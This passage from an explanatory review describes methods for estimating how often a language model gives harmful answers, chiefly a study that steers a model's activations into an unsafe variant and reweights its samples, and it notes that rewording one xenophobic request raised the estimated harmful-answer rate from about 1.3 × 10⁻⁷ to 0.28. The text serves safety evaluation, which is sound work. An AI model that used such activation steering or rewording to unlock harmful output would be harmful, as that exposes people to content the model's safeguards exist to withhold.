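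The other problem fixes the input and asks how often a model's randomly sampled answers are harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do use the cross-entropy method for this problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations, sample answers from it, and weight those answers to estimate the original model's rate of harmful output. They use the cross-entropy criterion to choose three settings: how strongly to shift the activations, how much of the original model to mix in, and after how many tokens to switch back to the original model.

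Unlike the multilevel algorithm, the method used by Angell and colleagues has no intermediate thresholds. They try a grid of settings once, because the unsafe versions already produce enough harmful answers. Fitting three numbers also leaves less room for error than changing the probability of every token. Switching back early helps because every token after the switch multiplies the weight by exactly 1.

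On harmful requests, the estimates generally agreed with plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The plain estimates used 10,000 answers per request, so they can't confirm the smallest values, such as 5 × 10⁻¹². An estimate that low may simply mean that the unsafe model's harmful answers are unlike those the original model would give. The method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* is meant to avoid this by raising the probability of every rare-event output by a similar factor.

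Small changes in wording can matter more than any of these errors. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For a reworded request with much the same meaning, their estimate was 0.28. A developer who wants a failure rate for actual use therefore also needs a realistic distribution of requests, just as O'Kelly and colleagues needed a realistic model of traffic.
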